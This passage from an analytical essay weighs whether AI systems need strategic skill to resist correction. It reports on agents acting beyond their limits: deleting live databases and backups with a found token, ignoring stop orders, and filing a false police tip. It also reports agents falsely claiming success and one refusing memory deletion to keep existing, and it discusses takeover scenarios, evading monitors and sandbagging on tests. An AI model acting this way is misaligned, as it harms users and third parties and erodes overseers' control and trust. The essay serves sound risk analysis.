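and the attempt succeeds about 8% of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the result is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making the system one and a half times as reliable at each step makes it more than seven times as likely to succeed overall. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed at each step about 87% of the time. This is a good reason to think that lasting resistance could be rare among mediocre systems and then become common quite suddenly as they improve.

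A single serious weakness can also make lasting resistance unlikely. If a system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 20% chance of hiding what it does, its overall chance of success is about 16%. The payroll agent is an example, because it is very bad at concealment despite being excellent at tax codes.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. An administrator who never reads the logs, for example, makes it easier for a system both to hide and to move money. Suppose half of all firms are lax and half are strict, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in a lax firm and 30% of the time in a strict one. The average for each step is still 60%. But an attempt succeeds about 59% of the time in a lax firm and 0.2% of the time in a strict one, which averages to roughly 30%. That is almost four times the figure for independent steps, and the difference comes entirely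 from the variation between firms.

Success at one step can also make another harder. Renting servers leaves invoices and an ally might talk, which would make hiding harder. If getting resources and help cut the chance of hiding from 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall from about 8% to about 4%. If we don't know how the steps are related, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 60% when each has a 60% chance, and from 50% to 90% when each has a 90% chance. These ranges overlap, so in principle the less skilful system could succeed more often.

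Multiplying is still correct if each percentage is the chance of succeeding at that step given success at all the earlier ones, but people find such chances hard to estimate. Carlsmith warns about this difficulty in his report, which multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. His estimate was about 5% when he published the report and above 10% a year later. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and so treat the steps as less closely related than they are. Adding steps also tends to lower the final estimate, because few people like to give any step a probability close to 100%. But using only one or two steps can hide how much has to go right.

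The list of steps may also be wrong. If a system has two independent ways of completing each step, each with a 60% chance, then it completes each step 84% of the time and all five about 42% of the time. If the firm has already given it money and loyal colleagues, it has only three steps left, and at 60% each it has about a 22% chance of completing them. Wide access has then nearly tripled its chances, from about 8% for all five steps, without making it any more skilful. A system with a 90% success rate at each step would still have a 73% chance over the same three steps.

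All these figures are for a single attempt. A system that can fail and try again has better odds, which depend on how quickly people respond.

### Making the claim testable

A bolder version of the reply holds that AI poses no existential risk until AI agents are about as good at real-world strategy as world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. This standard has some advantages over "human-level AI" in general, because an AI system might surpass every human chemist and still be a poor negotiator, or the other way round.

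But if being "good at real-world strategy" means being able to get one's way in the world as it is, it depends partly on resources. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic ability in this sense, however well it reasoned, and one running on a laptop would have very little until someone gave it money and connections. Access is then part of strategic ability, so the claim that only strategically able systems are dangerous is nearly true by definition.

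On this definition, giving the payroll agent control of another ten thousand bank accounts would make it a better strategist without changing its code. If it then survived six years of attempts to remove it, a defender of the reply could say that its survival showed strategic skill, so no possible event would count against the claim that lasting resistance needs such skill.

The crude program mentioned earlier, which controls nuclear weapons, poses an existential risk because one malfunction could cause a catastrophe. The bolder version of the reply is therefore false unless controlling the weapons counts as strategic ability, and that definition would make the program a highly capable strategist even though it cannot plan.

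To make the reply testable, strategic competence has to mean a skill that researchers can measure separately from access, and before anyone knows how a deployment turns out. They could give several systems the same accounts, tools and permissions, and test how well each one plans, predicts opponents, conceals things and recovers from setbacks. (How well current models do on such tests is a separate matter.) A version of the reply that could turn out to be false would then be:

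*A misaligned system that scores poorly on these tests will not outlast sustained attempts to remove it for any longer than an equally useful program without goals or plans would, even if it has wide access.*

The comparison with an ordinary program limits the claim to what the AI system itself contributes to its survival. This limit is needed because a firm may take years to replace any software it depends on. If the claim were that weak systems never last, a single bad payroll program that a firm had tried and failed to replace for six years would refute it.

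The access view and the strategic view have the same implications in most cases. On both views, people would quickly remove an AI that is a poor strategist with little access, while a good strategist with wide access would cause trouble. The views differ on poor strategists with wide access. If these systems repeatedly outlasted comparable ordinary programs, for instance because their routine work had left working accounts on hundreds of servers, the restated reply would be false. If they lasted no longer, the access view would lose much of its support as an explanation of resistance, though wide access could still make accidents far worse.

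The restated claim is also more modest than the original. It is consistent with the possibility that weak systems could do enormous and permanent damage, and could stay in place for years for reasons unrelated to their skill.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers already rely on something like this reply when they decide which models need special safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. Every framework METR examined for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

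The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is a clear example. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", which Google sets by working out how a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither kind of threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, on the grounds that it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the scenarios in question.

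For misalignment, the lower threshold concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment). A model reaches this threshold when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is quite close to the third and fourth premises. A model that can't work out its situation or evade basic oversight presumably can't resist people who want to correct it.

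The same part of the framework sets two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google thinks misalignment, misuse and wider social risks could become severe at these levels.

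Under the framework, Google considers a model's access mainly after the model has crossed a capability threshold. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. Its possible safeguards include limiting the model's affordances, monitoring it and auditing it. Google also considers affordances when it first identifies risks, and it has other safety practices for models below the thresholds. But whether this part of the framework applies depends on a model's capability, not on how much access it has.

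Google DeepMind has published tests for the skills in the lower threshold. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* presents them as possible evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The paper concerns scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's. It argues that a model that fails the tests is very likely incapable of scheming successfully in deployment, and it makes this case for the latest Gemini models at the time.

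The argument is sensible about scheming, but it depends on real oversight being at least as good as the oversight in the tests. A model that cannot get past basic monitoring in a laboratory may not need to at a firm with no monitoring. Likewise, in the five-step example, the same system did far better in lax firms than in strict ones. The argument also assumes that the tests bring out a model's full abilities, which would be false if the model could deliberately underperform.

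The loss-of-control chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate "holistic assessment" of these risks alongside its assessments of capability levels. This is a useful addition because a capability threshold can be no more reliable than the theory of danger used to set it.

If the restated reply is true, a payroll model that falls well below every threshold will not do much to prevent its own removal, even if it serves 5,000 customers. Google's approach would then give the correct result for the model, but testing the model would not show whether those customers could still pay anyone if it were removed.

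## The view that institutions keep bad systems in place

On the institutional view, most bad AI systems will last because the people who could remove them either don't notice the fault or decide they can't do without the system. The system therefore doesn't have to outwit anybody to stay in use. For example, 5,000 firms could all know that the payroll agent they use is faulty and still be running it a year later.

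### Measures that hide the fault

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes, for example, but it can't easily count the crimes it has prevented. Trial and error works well for lowering the number of reports, because each new tactic produces a figure to compare with the last one. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help people much more with measurable goals than with the goals they really care about.

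An AI system trained to reduce crime reports may at first do so most easily by preventing crime, but later suppressing complaints may work better. Christiano thinks people will limit this problem for a while by choosing better measures and banning particular abuses. But as the systems grow more complicated, people will need AI to do that job, and they will have to train it on something measurable too. Any large reform would then threaten the scores that millions of AI systems were working to raise.

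Even a weak system could cause the early part of this problem. Suppose the payroll agent's owners judge it by the number of open discrepancies, which stood at 300 when they bought it. An ordinary program with an arithmetic bug might raise the number to 350, and somebody would look into it. The agent, without trying to hide anything, deletes the conflicting records and brings the number down to zero, so by that measure it is the best payroll system the owners have had. They might not learn otherwise until a tax inspector asks for the missing records.

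Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, but they would also be getting richer for a while. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

This is a plausible account of why people might fail to object, but the AI in it does not stay weak. By the end, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that AI systems have refined by trial and error. The second half of the essay, which is about systems that seek influence, is close to the strategic view. These systems make themselves useful and look harmless until society could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. People can suppress them only while people understand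 more than the systems do.

### Competition for the same job

Removing one bad system may change little if another takes over its work. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue no matter which person, company or machine carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, explains these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

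Critch tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt AI that recommends more profitable decisions, and soon they let it manage their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and their AI systems pursue something like maximum production. In one version, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. Both versions end in human extinction because competition rewards automation at every stage, whichever company automates first.

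In a third version, banks and governments try to adapt. Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When some people ask governments to shut the companies down, the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. The courts don't help either, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and the companies' goods are cheap and plentiful.

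These are stories, and Critch doesn't explain well enough why efficient companies would come to ignore everybody's interests. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders well would presumably warn them before the company used up the drinking water. But the board might already have told it to stop consulting shareholders, because rival boards had done so and meetings were slowing the company down. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its rivals.

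Suppose the firm replaces the payroll agent with a rival product whose maker trained it on the same measure. The administrator has completely corrected one system, but the firm is still losing records. This can happen without either product showing lasting resistance to correction.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions can't run without people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier or an official can refuse an order. If AI did this work instead, governments and companies would have less reason to respond when people objected.

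Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI sought power and every system did what its user asked. Competition would push decision-makers to use fewer people, because those who refused would lose out to those who agreed. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so someone who might have become a payroll clerk could choose another career several years before AI was good enough to do the job.

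A remedy in one area could also cause problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the state more, while the state would depend on them less.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, countries whose governments get their income from oil or similar sources and so rely less on taxing their citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to the public, which is reasonable evidence that dependence on citizens matters, though not of how much. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions that already work well may survive losing some of the pressures that shaped them.

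Chin and colleagues describe a similar problem inside a single organisation. A firm buys an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals. The firm later wants to change those goals, but it keeps them because the system can't readily adapt and a replacement would cost too much. The system needs only modest abilities to have this effect. They also argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, the finance department might have the cheap payroll it wanted while the staff have no way of getting paid correctly.

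### Less competent defenders

Most stories about an AI takeover feature a brilliant AI. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI [artificial superintelligence] Failure Scenarios*, thinks this is because the writers assume that people would defend themselves fairly well. To convince sceptics, a writer has to show that AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation. Kendiukhov would rather ask what a moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilisation that responds badly to new technological threats, and he lists embarrassing mistakes at AI companies as evidence that ours responds badly.

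In one of his scenarios, a government orders a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they are bad for industry. In another, companies skip alignment techniques that would raise their costs by 2%. Some people help a misaligned AI openly because they agree with its goals or make money from it, so it doesn't need to deceive them. Affection might also be enough, since users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned to keep it when the company withdrew it. In the bleakest scenario, AI systems and human sympathisers slowly develop a dangerous virus, partly in public view, while the people with the power to stop them are busy with other things.

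Kendiukhov's argument lowers the skill an AI would need, but the AI would still need a lot. His AIs are slightly better than people in the relevant fields and can do original scientific work, which makes them far more capable than the payroll agent. Incompetence could also prevent the catastrophe. One commenter on the essay points out that continuing AI research relies on many things working, so a disaster might wreck the chip factories or laboratories while leaving survivors. Another commenter hopes that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful.

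Institutions with poor checks can still correct mistakes quickly. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, which advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The company's internal investigation found that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced the offensive slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The AI tool needed no skill to get past these checks, but the promotion led to mass outrage and a boycott, and the chief executive lost his job.

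### Whether misalignment makes any difference

One objection to the institutional view is that it describes bad governance, and misalignment plays no part in the explanation. Organisations keep plenty of bad software that has no goals. Britain's Horizon accounting system and Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, for example, both ran for years while people complained.

The substitution test can check whether the institution caused a delay in correcting a particular AI. It compares the AI with an equally useful program that has no goals or plans. If correcting that program would have been just as slow, the delay came from the institution.

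The objection often holds up well under this test. The expensive system that Chin and colleagues describe could be any large piece of business software. Kulveit and colleagues come close to conceding the point, since their scenario can happen without any individual AI system disobeying its users. They conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this scenario.

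Misalignment still matters because it can be the reason a system needs correcting. A well-aligned payroll agent might be just as hard to replace, but its owners would have much less reason to replace it.

It can also make the fault harder to see. In the earlier example, the program with an arithmetic bug raised the number of open discrepancies to 350, which got people's attention, whereas the agent reduced it to zero, so the agent would probably last longer. But a ten-line script that deleted every conflicting record would also reduce the number to zero, and it would probably last just as long. In both cases, the fault delays correction by improving the figure people use to look for faults. Training an AI system to improve that figure can easily create such a fault by accident, and the system needs no strategic competence to benefit from it.

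### Whether institutions correct themselves

Another objection is that institutions usually correct their mistakes eventually. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 Klarna reported that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people averaged eleven. Klarna drastically slowed its hiring. Service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

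A discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* gives a general reason to expect such reversals: an organisation that concentrates on keeping customers in the short term will lose them in the long term. It also includes the argument that politicians are under fairly weak pressure to pursue measurable targets, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP. If so, the process Christiano describes would be slower in government than he suggests.

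But Klarna had good reasons to change course, because it depended on its customers and could still hire people to serve them. Other people harmed by AI have had much less influence. Chin and colleagues also mention the Dutch authorities, who used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag benefit applicants as high-risk and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Those families suffered most of the harm from the mistakes and could not go elsewhere for benefits. Correction is likely to be slowest where the people harmed by a fault have no influence over the people who could fix it.

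Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will put many more people in that position. They argue that past institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. That check would weaken if AI did the work. The record of self-correction is therefore good evidence about firms that still need their staff and customers, but weaker evidence about a largely automated economy.

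Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubts that society could stay partly out of control for long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expects they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation on social media. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, he thinks they would lose nearly all control over the future. Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano accepted that the slow stage might look quite brief to an onlooker, but he still thinks it is the important stage because it contains the last moments when people could have done something.

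### Two kinds of capability

The institutional view may seem to require high capability after all, because people don't come to depend on a useless system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the main cause of human disempowerment in their scenario would be machines that are "more competitive" than people at almost everything.

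The objection is right that dependence requires capability, but it requires the ability to do useful work, whereas the claim that lasting resistance needs high capability was about strategic competence. The payroll agent's owners may keep it because it knows tax codes, even if it doesn't know that anyone plans to remove it.

Productive capability doesn't have to be high in absolute terms either. As a rough rule, a firm will keep a faulty system if

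yearly cost of its faults × years the managers look ahead < cost of replacing it

Suppose the payroll agent's mistakes cost $50,000 a year, a replacement would cost $400,000, and the managers look three years ahead. The mistakes would cost $150,000 over that time, so the managers keep the agent. They would replace it only if they looked more than eight years ahead, or if the mistakes cost more than about $133,000 a year. If the old payroll clerk still worked there and could take over for $40,000, the managers would replace the agent straight away. The agent is equally good at payroll in both cases. It only has to be better than the firm's remaining alternatives for the firm to depend on it, and those could be very poor once the clerk has gone.

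(If the owners calmly decide that the mistakes are worth $50,000 a year, nobody has tried to correct the agent and it hasn't shown lasting resistance. That would change if the auditors ordered a replacement, two attempts to install one failed, and the agent was still running payroll years later.)

Chin and colleagues give organisations advice that would make an AI system easier to replace. They suggest giving the system more responsibility in small, reversible steps, much as a firm promotes an employee, and reducing its role or even removing it if it does worse than what it replaced. They also recommend a fallback plan for work that would still need doing without the AI.

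An AI that is poor at strategy may stay in place because a firm needs it. This would be consistent with the testable version of the strategic view, but it would undermine the comforting idea that people will promptly remove any system that isn't clever enough to stop them.

The two kinds of capability are easy to tell apart in payroll, because calculating a tax deduction doesn't require outmanoeuvring anyone, but they are much harder to separate in some other jobs. The AI systems in Critch's story manage staff, settle conflicts and negotiate deals, all of which involve predicting how people will react. A company might keep such a system because it negotiates well, and the same skill could help it argue against its own removal.

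## Is the harm done by weak agents local and recoverable?

The payroll agent is invented, but since 2025 real agents with wide access have made similar mistakes. These mistakes test the first half of the strategic view, which holds that weak systems do only local harm and that people notice this harm, undo it and correct the system. "Weak" here means weak at strategy. Some of these agents ran on leading models and wrote good code, but none did anything clever to stay in place.

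### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The agent could change the app's live database, and it deleted it during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

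When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation and told him the damage was permanent. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had ruled out a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) and said it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes.

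The agent's answer looks more like an error than a lie, as some coverage called it, since an agent that wanted the deletion to stick would hardly have confessed to it. But a confident error can hinder repairs even if the agent has no strategic competence. A ten-line script could have deleted the same data, but it wouldn't have given wrong advice about recovery afterwards, which might have led a more trusting user to give up on the data.

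PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, had a worse accident on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor, was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It looked for another way to proceed and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry describes the token as "broadly scoped". With a single command, which took nine seconds according to Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

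The token gave the agent an affordance nobody had intended. This is a small real example of what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, because the agent used its existing access to get more. It did so to finish a chore and didn't use the token again afterwards.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers cannot operate without its service. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reported that PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, so rental firms went into the weekend without recent reservations and sign-ups. Railway at first indicated that it could recover nothing. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's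 Hardware, and it then widened its policy of delaying permanent deletion by 48 hours. Most of the details come from Crane, but Railway's response leaves little doubt that the deletion happened.

The harm at PocketOS reached rental firms that had never used the agent, so it was not local in the ordinary sense. But it stopped growing after nine seconds, and nothing prevented Crane from switching the agent off.

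### An inbox and a police website

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and other services. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reported, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. Yue said the agent lost her instruction when it condensed its history to save space (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). Ying and colleagues produced the same failure in experiments by dropping prohibitions from a summary.

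Yue noticed while it was happening and repeatedly told the agent to stop, with no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the program there.

The agent did nothing to keep Yue from the computer, though for a minute or so it seemed to be resisting correction. An ordinary email script with no remote off switch would have run just as long. The agent did have a chat window that looked like an off switch. But a language model processes a message telling it to stop as more text and may or may not act on it, whereas ending the program works whatever the model does.

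Yue could probably have recovered most of the emails. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the agent archived some and deleted others, and Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while nobody was watching. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. The model used the form to claim it had seen someone who matched the description near the scene.

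Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) lists the rules for the test. The model was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". None of these rules clearly prohibits submitting a witness form. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test records, and shut down the test the same day. It told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records and confirmed that the email about it had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

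Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several related cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes what happened, though Anthropic had no part in limiting the damage. The report attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, where a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. (Stix and colleagues use the same word for how hard an event is to interrupt.) The PocketOS agent's search for a token fits Anthropic's description well.

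The tip stayed hidden for so long because Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests first and left tests it considered less risky until last, not because of anything the model did. Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police, and said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Incident reports usually come from the victim and leave out a lot. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records a deliberate test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines in February 2026. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a chat server, storage and a lasting memory. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights,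 and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Shapira and colleagues were also looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their eleven case studies are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but little evidence of how likely it is.

Many of the failures involved obeying the wrong person. An agent called Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, along with the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to hand over a fictional person's Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. Two other agents kept a growing file on everyone who asked them to remember a conversation,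 without telling their owner. About ten emails with large attachments were enough to disable the email server.

The agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so after suggesting alternatives and asking for confirmation, it wiped its own email setup and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash's owner, who had spent a long time getting the email to work, had to set it up again by hand.

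One failure is directly relevant to the access view, which expects agents to leave working accounts and programs behind as a by-product of routine work. A researcher asked Ash to keep a file up to date and monitor it. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and declared the job complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the scripts would be hard to manage and shut down later, but it left the existing ones running. The scripts would have kept running if the owner had switched off Ash and forgotten about them. However, two scripts on one known machine are easy to find, and Ash had not tried to hide them.

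The agents showed very little initiative. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every half hour to check whether anything needs doing, and the agent can also schedule its own tasks. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents hardly ever used these features to pursue a goal. Mostly they asked people for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after its owner told it to act on its own. One agent told to check its email and respond kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop.

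Ash came closest to resisting correction. When a researcher complaining about a privacy breach pressed it to delete its entire memory file, it refused, saying it would cease to exist "as a coherent agent". A few days later, somebody changed their display name to match the owner's, opened a new private channel and told Ash to delete its memory and configuration files, which it did.

The owners had no trouble taking agents down. One owner panicked when two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and took one of the agents down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them to continue.

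### How the cases compare

| Case | Access and action | Who noticed, and when | Undone | Not undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, deleted | The user, soon afterwards | The data, by a rollback | Lost time |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Email account, over 200 messages deleted | The owner, during the deletion | Probably most of the messages | Probably little |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cloud storage token, database and backups deleted | The founder, within a day | The data, by 27 April | 30-hour outage for rental firms |
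| Philadelphia, July 2026 | Public web form, false tip sent | The developer, after 72 days | Little to undo, as no detective saw the tip | Time the police spent on it |
| *Agents of Chaos*, February 2026 | Email, chat and full use of a machine, various failures | The researchers, who were watching | Email setup, by hand | Disclosure of private emails |

People corrected the agent easily in all five cases once they knew about the problem. Noticing and undoing the harm was not always as easy, and depended a great deal on where each agent was working.

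### What made the harm recoverable

The strategic view gives the credit to the agents' weakness, but in both database cases the data came back because a copy existed where the deletion had not reached it. When a database disappears, its owner loses whatever changed since the newest surviving copy:

work lost = time of deletion − time of newest surviving copy

PocketOS would have lost three months of records if it had only had its own backup, but Railway's disaster copies reduced the loss to little or nothing. The backups on the same volume as the database were useless, as were the payroll firm's when the agent could delete them too. Neither Lemkin nor Crane could count on a recovery at first, which suggests that both were partly lucky.

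Having a person watching helped Yue but could not have helped Crane. Suppose an agent is deleting three emails a second from an inbox of 20,000, and its owner takes a minute to reach the computer and stop it. She will lose 180 emails and save the rest. If the agent can delete the whole inbox with one command, she will save nothing. A human supervisor is therefore a good safeguard against harm that builds up gradually, but can't prevent harm done in a single step unless the system waits for approval first.

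Recovery was also easier because each accident had a single source and few victims. Railway's staff could concentrate on one customer's lost volume, and other firms' databases were unaffected. If the same command had run at thousands of companies that afternoon, they would all have been competing for help from the same engineers.

The agents' weakness made correction easier, because it kept them from hiding what they had done or going after the remaining copies. In Philadelphia it may also have limited the harm. The model left the name and contact details blank, and a convincing tip from a reachable witness might have sent a detective to somebody's door. But weakness also helped cause the harm. A more competent agent might have realised that a token for web domains should not be used to delete storage, and might have known that Replit's rollback worked. Greater ability doesn't guarantee restraint,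 though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

Most of the protection came from the rollbacks, off-site copies and spam filters that engineers and administrators had set up, mainly to deal with human error, broken hardware and junk mail. The reply is right that these harms stayed limited, but it attributes too much of this to the systems' weakness. The same weak agent with the same access could easily do permanent harm at a firm without such safeguards.

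### What would break the pattern

Some actions cannot be undone. After Jarvis sent the email, its owner could have changed the bank account, but nobody could have made the medical details private again. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover once the stranger has spent it. An agent that controls a machine can injure someone. Developers can reduce such risks by delaying these actions, as Railway did with deletions. However, a delay helps only if somebody checks the action before it takes effect, and it makes the agent less useful for urgent work.

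A harm that one victim could recover from may not be recoverable when it hits many at once. Suppose the payroll agents delete the records of all 5,000 firms on the same night, and a cloud provider holds copies but can restore only 20 customers a day. The last firm would wait 250 days for its records and might go out of business before then. To restore everyone within a week, the provider would need to work about 36 times as fast. The agents could cause this without planning it, because they all share the same fault.

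Small errors that nobody looks for could add up as well. If the agent underpaid each of two million employees by $5 a month, few would query it, but the total would be $120 million a year. At that rate, it would take nearly 12 years to reach the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to use the term "loss of control". The firms could repay the money if they still had accurate records. If the agent had also altered the records to match, the firms would have no way to work out whom they owed.

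Errors can also repeat before anyone notices them. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form during tests, 19 of them in August, according to press reports that Novaknown collected. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. By August, the false murder tip had gone unread for weeks. If Anthropic had found it in July, it might have stopped its agents from submitting forms in time to prevent most of the applications.

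Even so, none of this would make an agent any harder to switch off.

### Incidents that nobody found

The public knows about these cases because somebody noticed a problem and reported it. Lemkin and Yue both worked in technology and posted about their accidents, and Yue's post had close to 10 million views. Somebody less well known who lost 200 emails would probably not have made the news. Reports can also disappear. Vanlightly mentions that Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files a few days after the Replit accident. The user's post about it is now gone.

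Known incidents therefore overrepresent harm that is easy to notice. Suppose agents cause 100 obvious accidents, such as deleted databases, and 900 quiet ones, such as slightly wrong payments. If people notice 90% of the obvious accidents and 5% of the quiet ones, they will know about 90 obvious accidents and 45 quiet ones. Two-thirds of the known accidents would be obvious, although nine-tenths of all accidents were quiet. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that harm from AI agents is usually easy to spot.

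The bias matters less for very large accidents. If an agent had permanently destroyed the records of a major bank, the bank could hardly have kept it secret from its customers. The lack of any such case is evidence that weak agents had not caused obvious harm on that scale by late 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about small errors in payroll, lending or medical records.

Even a company that keeps detailed records can miss its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which came to light only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR. Anthropic then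 widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests if Claude is good at recognising misbehaviour by Claude models. A 400-person firm that uses an agent to run its payroll is unlikely to keep such an archive or to employ anyone who would think of searching it.

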